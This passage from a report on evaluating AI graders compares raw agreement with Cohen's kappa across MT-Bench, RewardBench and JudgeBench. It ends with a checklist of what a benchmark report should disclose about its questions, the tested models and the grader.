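where p is the raw agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side gives each verdict. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. A grader that accepts every answer gets a kappa of 0, even if its raw agreement is 90%.

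Norman and colleagues compared raw agreement with kappa for 21 graders on MT-Bench, RewardBench and JudgeBench, a benchmark whose answers are objectively right or wrong. The table shows how far kappa, multiplied by 100, fell below the percentage of raw agreement.

| Benchmark | Average difference | Range across the graders |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 38.6 | 33.8–41.3 |
| JudgeBench | 23.7 | 8.1–38.5 |
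| RewardBench | 10.2 | 5.8–21.3 |

The best grader on MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 84.9% raw agreement but a kappa of 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the difference to chance agreement of about a third, since there are three possible verdicts: the first answer, the second answer or a tie. But chance agreement of a third would give a kappa of 0.77. The rest of the difference probably comes from the cases that people called a tie, which the raw figures leave out and kappa seems to include.

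On RewardBench, raw agreement and kappa are more consistent with each other. With two equally likely verdicts, chance agreement is 50%, so Gemini's raw agreement of 95.6% should give a kappa of about 0.91, close to the reported 0.90.

Kappa also depends on the tested model's accuracy. A grader that accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones has a kappa of 0.74 when it marks a model with 90% accuracy, but 0.85 when it marks one with 50% accuracy. Benchmark builders should therefore report the grader's true and false positive rates as well, ideally for each tested model.

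A grader that does well on one benchmark won't necessarily do well on another. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa of the 21 graders on MT-Bench and the second-lowest on JudgeBench. The researchers had turned off the built-in reasoning of seven graders to make the comparison fairer, so those graders may do better in normal use.

### What a benchmark report should disclose

Norman and colleagues recommend a minimum set of checks for any grader: reporting kappa, showing the grader each pair of answers in both orders, repeating the grading at least three times, and using at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness. These checks cover only the grader, while many of the failures in earlier sections came from the questions or the tested model's settings. The table lists what a reader needs to know about all three roles.

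| What to disclose | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The question writer's model, version, tools and source documents | Questions that are clear only to someone who has the source |
| Any models that filtered or selected the questions | Lower scores for those models because the filter removed questions they could answer |
| Who checked the reference answers, how many they checked and how many were wrong | Correct answers marked wrong |
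| The tested model's tools, harness and reasoning effort | A gap between models that comes from their settings |
| The dates of any searches, and any websites blocked | Outdated facts, or benchmark answers found online |
| The grader's model, version, prompt and length limits | Score changes caused by a new grader or by answers too long for it to read |
| Whether the grader had a reference answer and had to follow it | Better answers rejected because the reference was wrong |
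| The grader's tools | Recent facts rejected because the grader couldn't look them up |
| Model families that appear in more than one role | Self-bias, or a shared mistake that passes as correct |
| The grader's true and false positive rates for each tested model, with the number of human labels | A ranking reversed because the grader recognises one model's right answers more often |
| Results for both orders in pairwise grading | A preference for whichever answer comes first |

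Publishing the tested models' answers and every verdict lets other people check most of these points and regrade the answers later. If the questions must stay private, the operators can give the same files to an outside auditor.
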